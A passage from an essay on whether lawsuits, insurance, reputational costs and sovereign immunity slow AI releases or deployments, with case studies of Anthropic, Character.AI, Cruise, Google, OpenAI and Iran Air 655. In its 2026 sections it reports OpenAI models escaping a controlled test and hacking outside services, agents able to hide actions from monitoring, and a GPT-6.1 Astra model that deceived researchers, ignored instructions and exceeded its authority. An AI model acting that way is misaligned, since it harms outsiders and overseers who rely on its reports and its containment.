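The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not to withdraw any model, and Claude stayed on sale. Anthropic had already begun to change how it obtained books. According to Alsup's ruling, in early 2024, months before the authors sued, it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. It then bought and scanned printed books in very large numbers, having by then become less keen on pirated copies for legal reasons. This is one of the better examples of deterrence in the AI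 industry, because the company changed its conduct before anyone had sued. But the change was in how Anthropic obtained training data, and nothing in the case suggests that it released fewer models or released them later.

Injury claims don't multiply in the same way. If fifty families each settled for $10m, the total would be $500m, a third of what Anthropic paid over books. Juries can award much more, and the nearest comparison is the litigation against Meta over harm to children on social media. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta’s attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury awarded $375m in March 2026, and that in August a judge added more than $500m and ordered Meta to overhaul its products for young users. Meta is appealing. Its revenue in 2025 was about $200bn, so the combined award is less than two days' sales. The order to redesign probably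 matters more to Meta than the money.

Character.AI was small enough for legal costs to matter much more, and in October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". However, Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports from the court filings that the business was unsustainable even without the legal problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays his finding that the company spent $56.1m on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7m a month, when its revenue had never exceeded $5.3m a month. The lawsuits made the company fail sooner, and may have made it harder to raise more money.

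The bankruptcy is also an example of a company being judgment-proof. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* puts the company's estimated liabilities between $50m and $100m, and says the company hoped to use the proceedings to settle all the legal claims against it together. In December it announced sales that would bring in $44.7m in cash: $24.7m for the app and business, and $20m from Disney for a technology licence. That is less than the lowest estimate of its liabilities, so people with unsettled claims may recover only part of them.

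The chatbots are likely to stay online. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the buyer, a new company backed by a venture fund, will not take over the accounts or data of users under 18, and that the sales still need a judge's approval. State attorneys general had opposed the sale of users' data, so they are at least as likely as the families to have brought about that limit on the deal.

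### Insurers

Most American businesses carry a commercial general liability policy, which pays if the business injures someone or damages their property. Older policies don't mention AI, and brokers call the AI cover they provide "silent". Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* cites an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover are covered silently.

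Insurers have begun to withdraw coverage for AI. In late 2025 several of them, including W. R. Berkley, asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the industry, then produced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Another, CG 35 08, applies to bodily injury and property damage from a firm's products or completed work. By mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states.

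These numbers overstate how much cover insurers have withdrawn, because a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October 2026 that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, wants a more nuanced approach. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so its objection is unsurprising.

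The exclusions matter most to firms that use AI. Suppose a clinic lets a chatbot answer patients' questions, and a patient follows a bad answer and is hurt. If the clinic's policy includes form CG 40 47, the clinic may have to pay the claim itself. A clinic that knows this has a good reason to delay using a chatbot, and such delays are the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But an exclusion can't make a firm more careful if the firm doesn't know about it, and many apparently don't. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, believes many firms have lost cover without realising it.

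Nobody sells insurance policies large enough for the firms that build AI. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models for up to $50m, a thirtieth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers want and could afford billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. It also reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to about $300m, though one of its sources put the figure much lower.

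In theory, this shortage could make a rich developer more careful, because it must pay large claims itself. The small policies available also bring some outside scrutiny. Before selling one, insurers often run simulations to see how often the model errs, which amounts to an audit, and developers buy insurance partly to reassure investors and regulators. Some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, so a developer would need new cover for each release. Others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which must rule out most large language models. An insurer could use such terms to delay a release if the developer needed the policy. But no American law requires AI developers to carry insurance, as Texas required of its oil drillers, and Hindustan Times' long account of the shortage mentions no developer that held back a model because it couldn't get insurance.

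David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested how insurers could get more leverage. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to refuse cover to the company's directors. Directors would then have a personal reason to act on such reports, but also to prevent staff from writing them.

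### Where the law is moving

The European Union has made the clearest change. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes this too hard to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, as long as the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive covers medically recognised harm to mental health. A European family in Garcia's position could avoid arguing over whether an app is a product, but would still have to show that it was defective.

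Companies can still avoid liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. Makers of AI models will presumably rely on it, but it may not help them much. Bloomberg Law notes that Anthropic concedes in its disclosures to investors that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". A court might find it hard to call a harmful answer undiscoverable if the company had warned investors that its models' outputs could be unpredictable.

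The directive excludes losses suffered by businesses, and it does not help someone unfairly refused a job by an AI system. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in such claims. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so those claims remain under each country's own law.

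American claims rest mainly on ordinary state negligence and product liability law. Section 230, the 1996 provision that largely shielded websites and social media companies from liability for what users posted, may protect AI companies less because their models help create the content. In California, people injured by a breach of the state's companion chatbot law have also been able to sue since January 2026, for at least $1,000 per violation. Another California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

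Members of Congress have proposed both allowing and limiting lawsuits against AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, as Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced it in 2025, would let people sue developers in federal court for defective products. The RISE Act, which Senator Lummis introduced the same year, would protect developers from suits over mistakes that doctors and other professionals make when using their tools, if the developers publish certain information about how the tools work. In October 2026, Kansas's attorney general said that the states suing OpenAI did not expect federal legislation soon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

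In 2026, Illinois legislators considered a broader shield, which OpenAI supported. The bill would have protected developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters, such as the deaths of a hundred people, if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. For a company that met those conditions, the share of such a harm that it has to pay for (s in the rule for delay) would fall to zero. Some in the industry have also asked the federal government to cover the largest liabilities. That would make payment to victims more reliable, but unless the government charged developers for the risk, it would weaken their reason to wait, much as the Illinois bill would.

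### Before release or afterwards

In the injury cases, companies released first and made their largest changes after someone had died and a family had sued. A company that sells implants has to recall them to fix a defect, whereas OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone overnight. Such repairs don't help the first people hurt, but they make delaying a release less valuable to the company, which expects to pay only for the harm done before the repair.

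The closest thing to a delayed release in this area is a postponed ChatGPT feature. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. It then postponed the feature, saying it first wanted to get better at predicting users' ages. The danger it described, that a minor would be mistaken for an adult, was close to what families were suing over. But regulators were asking about the same danger, and an embarrassing failure would have hurt OpenAI even if nobody could sue.

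Outsiders would also miss some delays, because a company's lawyers can have a product changed or dropped before anyone outside hears of it. Anthropic's move away from pirated books, for example, is public only because authors sued and a judge described it. The public record therefore probably understates how much liability affects products before release. But companies have often launched new models while injury suits were pending, so fear of such suits is unlikely to be a main influence on release timing unless the record is missing a great deal. Developers did withhold models and pause training in 2026, but they did so after security incidents.

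Besides penalties and damages, the eight states suing OpenAI want courts to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that these models are aligned with human values. Such an order would limit what OpenAI may build, before any release, and the company could not pay to avoid it.

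## Does fear of bad publicity outweigh the pressure to release before rivals?

A company can lose customers, investors and staff over a scandal even if a court would award little in damages. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expected AI companies with a good reputation for safety to attract better staff and more customers. They also thought safety research might help a company avoid the reputational damage of a large accident. They did not estimate how much money was at stake, but economists have done so for other industries, mostly by studying share prices.

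### What a damaged reputation costs

Researchers usually measure damage to a company's reputation with an event study. They estimate how its shares would have moved without the bad news, given what the whole market did, and compare this with how they moved when the news came out. They then subtract any fines and compensation from the extra fall in value and attribute the rest to reputation, because investors expect customers to buy less and lenders and suppliers to demand better terms.

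Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounting between 1978 and 2002. These companies lost 38% of their market value on average as the news came out. About a quarter of that loss corrected for the value the false accounts had added. Expected legal penalties explained another 9% of the loss, and damage to reputation explained the remaining two thirds. The reputational loss was roughly 25% of the average company's value and more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. A company that had inflated its value by $100m lost that $100m and about $308m more, of which $271m was reputation.

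The losses were larger at companies that depended more on implicit contracts, which are unwritten promises that customers and suppliers trust. AI developers are probably in this position, because few customers can check how a model will behave. But the study covers only companies that were caught. Nobody knows how many others falsified their accounts and kept their reputations, and an executive deciding whether to take a risk will consider the chance of not being caught.

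Pollution turned out very differently. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules also lost value, but only about as much as they paid in legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first report of an allegation lowered a company's share price by 1.69% on average. Among the cases with known penalties, the summary gives average legal costs of 2.26% of the company's value and an average fall in value of only 0.62%, so the fall was no larger than the legal costs alone would explain. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the result and found no significant reputational penalty in more recent cases either.

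A likely reason is that false accounts deceive the people who finance the company, while polluting a river harms people who may never have bought anything from it. The company's customers still get the same product.

Fraud and pollution differ in many other ways, so a comparison within one industry is more convincing. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) compared penalties that British financial authorities imposed between 2001 and 2011. The authorities normally published nothing until they had finished the investigation and set the penalty, so investors learned everything on one day. In the United States, news of an investigation often leaks out over several years. Of 341 cases, Armour, Mayer and Polo kept 40 that involved a listed company and had no earlier leak or other news that could have distorted the results.

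In 26 of these cases, the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products. Share prices fell by an average of 2.62% over three days, and after subtracting fines and compensation, the average reputational loss was 2.31% of the company's value. In the other 14 cases, the company had harmed outsiders, for example through poor checks against money laundering. Share prices rose by an average of 0.24%, too little to distinguish from zero, although the fines were slightly larger relative to the company's size. Fourteen cases is a very small sample, so the finding is persuasive mainly because American studies of fraud and pollution found a similar pattern. Armour and colleagues mention a large study of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses than earlier research had, possibly because it included less serious cases.

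In a column for VoxEU, they concluded that regulators should impose much greater penalties when the victims are outsiders. The market also penalizes a company that cheats its customers, but a regulator's fine may be the only penalty for a company that harms outsiders.

If AI follows this pattern, bad publicity will do little about some of the worst harms, which fall on outsiders rather than customers. A business whose AI assistant deletes its files can cancel its subscription, but someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic image has no subscription to cancel, and neither do the victims of a criminal who used a chatbot to plan an attack. Liability also works badly for such victims, who may struggle to trace the harm to a developer. Foreign civilians harmed by an army are outsiders too, so companies and armies are more alike in this respect than the usual argument assumes.

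The analogy has limits, because customers can sometimes learn something about a product from misconduct towards outsiders. A factory that pollutes a river can still make good paint, but if a company's AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers, the company's customers will wonder what it might do on theirs. Developers also depend on a small number of highly skilled staff, who may care about outsiders even if customers do not. Some staff have protested over military contracts.

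### A bystander's injury and a lost permit

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, suffered severely after one of its driverless taxis injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit the woman and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said the staff had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had heard about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. On 24 October the department suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety.

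Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video over a bad internet connection. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, apparently because they expected the video to show it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and did not find that the company had intended to deceive. In November 2024, though, Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had given federal investigators a false report.

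Cruise paid only small fines: $1.5m to the federal road safety regulator, $500,000 in the criminal case and $112,500 to a Californian regulator. It also reportedly settled with the injured woman for between $8m and $12m. Losing the permit did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10bn.

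The pedestrian wasn't a Cruise customer, but Cruise couldn't operate without the regulator's trust, so its case fits the research fairly well if regulators count among the parties a company depends on. We can't tell whether complete frankness would have saved the permit, because the department also judged the cars unsafe. General Motors also had other reasons to give up, including the cost of the business and growing competition from rivals such as Waymo.

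An American company needs no permit to release a chatbot. If it misled a regulator about an accident, it might face fines and a long investigation, but it could usually keep selling the product meanwhile. The Cruise case therefore shows how strong the pressure can be when an official can stop a business at once, which officials can rarely do to companies that build language models.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

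Google is the best-documented case of a company holding back a chatbot to protect its reputation. It announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two of LaMDA's engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public use it. Executives refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, according to *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* (Kruppa and Schechner, Wall Street Journal, 2023).

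The two engineers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which Megan Garcia later sued over her son's death. Google's caution kept its chatbot from the public but also helped create a less cautious competitor.

Google let small groups of people try LaMDA in a restricted app from August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Google staff asked at a company meeting soon afterwards whether Google had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, replied that Google had much more reputational risk than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively, since people rely on its search engine for accurate answers (Elias, 2022, *Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer if it moves too fast on AI-chat technology*, CNBC).

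Executives rarely say so plainly that fear for the company's reputation delayed a release. But Google also had commercial reasons to wait. It earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results. A chatbot's direct answers could make those advertisements less valuable, and each answer cost more to produce than an ordinary search. Dean's explanation was more flattering to Google than a commercial one. It is probably true but incomplete, and we don't know how long Google would have waited if chatbots had been an obvious source of profit.

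Google became less cautious after ChatGPT's success. *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (Grant, 2023, New York Times) described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and speed up the reviews that checked whether its products were fair. The main change in those few weeks was that waiting now meant leaving the market to OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Google's technology had not become much more reliable, and the company had as much reputation to lose as before.

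Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which astronomers had taken with another telescope in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8% that day, reducing the company's value by about $100bn.

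Investors may have worried more that Google was falling behind than that it had been careless, though people often cite the fall in its share price as proof of how much an AI error can cost. In percentage terms, the fall was about three times the average that Armour and colleagues found when British companies had harmed their own customers or investors, and it's hard to believe that investors cared so much about a fact of astronomy. The day before the fall, Microsoft had presented a new version of its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology, and a Google event in Paris that morning had disappointed many viewers. Microsoft's demonstration also contained factual errors, but its shares had no comparable fall when people noticed them.

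Google did not slow down in response. It opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* that employees who had tested the chatbot thought it gave dangerous advice, and that one had begged the company not to launch it. By mid-May, after Google had announced many more AI products, Alphabet's shares had recovered the whole loss.

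### Why a rival changes the decision

A small example shows how a competitor can make a cautious company hurry. Suppose that two companies have equally good models ready, and that each can release now or test for three more months. If they release at the same time, whether now or later, they share the customers equally and each earns $500m. If only one releases now, it attracts most of the customers and earns $800m, while the other earns $200m. Releasing without the extra tests also carries a 10% chance of a scandal that would cost the company $2bn, so its expected cost is $200m. Each company's expected profit is then:

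| | Second company waits | Second company releases now |
|---|---|---|
| First company waits | $500m each | First $200m, second $600m |
| First company releases now | First $600m, second $200m | $300m each |

Each company expects to earn $100m more by releasing now, whatever the other does. So both release and expect $300m each, although they would have had $500m each if both had waited. In terms of the rule for delay, having a rival raises the profit lost by waiting to $300m, more than the $200m that waiting saves. A company without a rival would lose nothing by waiting in this example, and that was roughly Google's situation in 2021.

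Several things could change this result. If customers were more loyal, so that the company that waited still earned $400m and its rival $600m, going first would bring in only $100m extra, less than the expected cost of the scandal, and both would wait. A company with a much better product might be in this position, because its customers would have little reason to leave during a short delay.

An accident that both companies hear about can have the same effect. Suppose it convinces them that the chance of a scandal is 20% rather than 10%. The expected cost of releasing early then rises to $400m, and both companies wait, even without an agreement. They wait only until they have fixed the problem or persuaded themselves that they have.

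A planned share listing could raise the cost of a scandal, since bad news just before the sale might lower the price of the whole company. If the listing doubled that cost to $4bn, both companies would again wait. But the company also wants to show investors that it is growing and has the best product, so it has more to lose by waiting too. Which effect is larger will vary by company.

The two companies could also promise each other to wait. Either could gain $100m by breaking the promise, but if the other then stopped waiting too, both would earn $200m less at every later release than if they had kept it. The promise is worth keeping if they expect to compete for long enough and each can see whether the other is doing the tests. A third company that hasn't made the promise could still spoil the arrangement.

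All of this assumes that a scandal would cost the company $2bn. If the victims were outsiders and customers didn't care, the cost might be $500m, and the expected cost of releasing early only $50m. A moderately loyal customer base would then be far from enough to make either company wait.

### Withheld models and paused training in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held back models or paused training several times, although Anthropic had also weakened its promise to pause. Both companies usually cited safety or security. The table lists their stated reasons beside other motives that could explain the same decisions, though no direct evidence shows that any of these other motives was decisive.

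| Decision | Reason the company gave | Other motives that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic rewrites its pledge to pause | Pausing alone does little good if rivals continue | Keeping customers and raising money |
| April: Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview | Attackers could use it to exploit software flaws | Fear of liability, limited computing power, publicity |
| July and August: OpenAI pauses some training | Securing its research systems and testing its safeguards | Claims by the hacked companies, official scrutiny, customers' trust |
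| September: OpenAI pauses training again | Strengthening its defences after a model reached the internet | The same, after a second embarrassing incident |
| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay reliably within its authority | Customers' complaints, an accident while raising money |

Anthropic's change of policy is strong evidence that competition makes companies less cautious. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for the company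 to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

Here the stated reason is competition, so there is less need to look for a hidden one. The new condition also matches the example above, in which a company can wait if its customers would stay. Kaplan's argument is partly about safety, since a careful company that stops may leave the most powerful models to careless ones. But a company that mainly wanted to protect its revenue could make the same argument, and nothing Anthropic has published would let an outsider tell whether safety or revenue is the main motive.

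Six weeks later, in April, Anthropic did restrict a model, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic said that the model was so good at finding and exploiting such flaws that a general release would be dangerous. That harm would fall largely on outsiders, and the evidence from pollution and money laundering suggests that investors would not have punished Anthropic much for it. Simple fear for its share value therefore doesn't explain the decision very well.

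Anthropic may have had other motives. The model was expensive to run, and a company short of computing power might have limited access anyway. Saying that a model is too powerful to release is also good advertising. Anthropic remained a competitor despite the restriction. It went on to sell models called Fable, and when OpenAI released a new model in November, OpenAI compared it with the most powerful Fable model.

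OpenAI paused some training after an accident in July, when its models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued in August.

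The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said it wanted to check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company had also found early signs that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and launched GPT-6 Astra in early September.

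OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", although it gave no figure. Security alone would be enough to explain the pause, because a company whose models escape from their tests has an urgent practical problem even if nobody finds out. But breaking into other companies' computers can also lead to lawsuits and prosecutions, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the large AI companies were under increased scrutiny. Security, legal risk and publicity were all reasons to pause, so OpenAI's decision doesn't show which mattered most.

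In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It then set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software as well as mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, and some reached the live internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI repaired the flaws and cut off internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the company statement cited in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of these organisations presumably had no contract with OpenAI,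 but all now had a reason to ask how safe its products were.

The clearest example of a withheld model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done.

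That is both a safety reason and a commercial one. GPT-6.1 was supposed to be better at working without human help, and a business that gives an agent access to its accounts will be very unhappy if the agent does things nobody authorised. Customers would have been among the first victims, and research on other industries finds that a company's reputation suffers most when its customers are harmed. OpenAI might therefore have shelved the model even if it cared only about profit. But a company that cared only about safety would have made the same choice, so the decision doesn't show that profit was OpenAI's only concern.

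OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 at some point in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade. Of the two training pauses whose length is known, one lasted two weeks and the other 11 days. Bad publicity and security problems together were enough to cause delays of this length despite intense competition. None of these decisions kept OpenAI out of the market for long, and the record contains no example of a leading company giving up its position to a rival out of caution.

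The money at stake may justify only short delays. In November OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25tn. British companies that had harmed their customers or investors lost an average of 2.31% of their value, and a scandal that did the same to OpenAI would cost it about $29bn. Delaying one upgrade for a few weeks probably costs much less, so a delay is worthwhile if it makes such a scandal even moderately less likely. But Armour and colleagues found smaller percentage losses at larger companies, and a delay long enough for customers to move to Anthropic could cost more than the scandal.

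Plans to sell shares to the public could have influenced both companies. When GPT-6.2 came out, Anthropic was days away from its listing, and OpenAI had postponed its own until the following year. Some investors might have preferred OpenAI to avoid another accident while it was raising money, and others might have wanted a new model before Anthropic's listing drew attention away. Bloomberg reports the order of events but no evidence that OpenAI chose the release date with either group in mind.

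The two companies have also begun to make public promises to each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should coordinate how fast it progresses, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and said that OpenAI would do the same. If the evaluators can report what they see, each company will find it easier to check whether the other is taking care, and a joint promise to wait would need such checks. But neither company has promised to hold back a model if the other does.

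A pilot review in 2026 suggests that such evaluators can find weaknesses a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, tested OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.

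## Can anyone sue a military over an error made by its AI?

The families suing OpenAI have to prove that the company did something wrong, but anyone who wants to sue an army must first get past sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. In the United States, the outcome depends mostly on where the harm happened and whether it came from fighting. For example, a driver could probably sue if an army drone crashed into their car during a test flight in Arizona, but a family almost certainly couldn't if targeting software misidentified their house as an enemy post in a war abroad.

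### How American law lifts immunity and restores it

Until 1946, people injured by a careless federal employee had little hope of compensation unless Congress passed a special act for them. The Federal Tort Claims Act then gave the government's consent to be sued in many such cases. A tort is a wrong, such as negligence, for which the victim can claim compensation, and the act makes the United States liable for its employees' torts roughly as a private employer would be. The government pays for many ordinary mistakes this way. Contino and Kuersten (2023), in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, put payments under the act at about $525m in the 2022 financial year.

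The act also contains exceptions that restore immunity for much of what a military does. Suppose the army trains a target-recognition model in Virginia, doesn't test it on pictures taken in bad weather, and then uses it in a war, where it mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher.

A claimant who blames the decision to skip the test faces the discretionary-function exception, which protects decisions that involve policy judgement, even bad ones. An official who weighs the cost of more testing against the need for the system is probably making such a decision. The claimant would have to show that the official broke a specific and binding federal rule. Contino and Kuersten cite *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), in which the Supreme Court let a suit over a polio vaccine go ahead because regulators had allegedly licensed it without test data that the law required. The claimant could make the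 same argument if a federal rule required bad-weather tests, but not if guidance left the choice of tests to officials.

The combatant-activities exception bars claims that arise from combat in time of war, including claims by Americans. Courts have read it broadly. In 1996, a court dismissed a claim by an army sergeant who had served in Saudi Arabia during the Gulf War and blamed toxins there, together with the army's medicines, for his child's birth defects. The court held that the claim arose from wartime activities, even though the child was conceived and born after he came home.

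Under the foreign-country exception, nobody can sue over an injury suffered abroad, even if all the carelessness was in the United States. As Cohen and Burrows explain, the Supreme Court refused in 2004 to allow such suits for negligence at headquarters, because a claimant could nearly always trace a foreign injury to poor training or supervision at home. A lawyer could likewise trace almost any bad strike involving AI to the people in Virginia who trained and tested the model, but the exception would still apply.

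American service members face another bar, which comes from the Supreme Court rather than the act. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the court ruled that they can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service. The ruling covered even a claim that an army surgeon had left a towel in a soldier's stomach. The court has justified the rule mainly by the needs of military discipline and by the disability and death benefits that service members already receive. If the model in the example directed fire at an American patrol, the wounded soldiers could not sue, but they would get those benefits from the government whether or not anyone had been careless. This is a little like strict liability with fixed awards, although it gives nobody a reason to find out what went wrong.

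The Feres rule also applies far from any battlefield. Cameron Beck, an air force sergeant, was off duty and riding his motorcycle home to lunch in Missouri when a government employee, distracted by her phone, turned a van into his path and killed him. The lower courts dismissed his widow's suit, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Sotomayor (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, agreed that the rule is hard to justify but thought it was up to Congress to change it. Justice Clarence Thomas wanted to hear the case and pointed out that the act's military exception covers only combat in wartime.

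Congress has been slow to let service members seek compensation from the military. In 2019 it let them claim for some malpractice by military doctors, through an administrative scheme rather than the courts. Kime (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would let service members sue US military for sexual assault*, describes a proposal modelled on that change. Neither would help a soldier injured by faulty software. Troops gained more room to sue contractors in April 2026, but Task & Purpose's *Military contractors no longer have 'immunity' to lawsuits brought by troops* notes that they still can't sue the government.

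| Rule | Whom it stops | Who may still be able to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary-function exception | People who blame a policy decision, such as how much testing to do | People who can show that an official broke a specific, binding federal rule |
| Combatant-activities exception | Anyone whose claim arises from combat in time of war | People hurt in peacetime accidents and exercises |
| Foreign-country exception | Anyone hurt abroad, whatever their nationality | People hurt in the United States |
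| Feres rule | Service members hurt in connection with their service, and often their families | Civilians hurt by the same accident |

More than one rule can apply to the same person. The parents of the children who died in Minab would face at least two, because the strike was an act of war and happened in Iran.

Congress can remove these bars. In 2022 it let people sue over contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. Veterans could sue despite Feres, and the government lost its discretionary-function defence. But the law, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2023), still excludes any claim that arises from combatant activities.

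A successful suit also puts less pressure on military officials who deploy an AI system than on company executives who do. According to Cohen and Burrows, an agency pays settlements of up to $2,500 from its own budget, and larger ones come from general government revenue. An army programme that causes a $10m settlement therefore keeps its budget unless Congress or a superior cuts it. Company executives don't personally pay damages either, but their bonuses and sometimes their jobs depend on the company's profits.

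### The families of Iran Air 655

The best test of these rules is a case from 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised weapon system that tracks aircraft and helps the crew identify and attack them. It was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic, and the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

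Some of the families sued the Navy for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defects in its design. The Navy's investigation had found that Aegis correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, so the error was at least partly the crew's. But the families could still argue that a better design would have made the correct information harder to miss. Lawsuits over AI in targeting would probably raise the same issue.

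The government argued that judges should not hear the case because the Constitution leaves the conduct of war to Congress and the president. Reinhardt (1992), writing for a federal appeals court in *Koohi v. United States*, rejected this argument. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled in 1900 that the Navy was wrong to seize two Spanish fishing boats during a war with Spain. The families were also asking only for money, so a judge would not have to tell the Navy how to fight.

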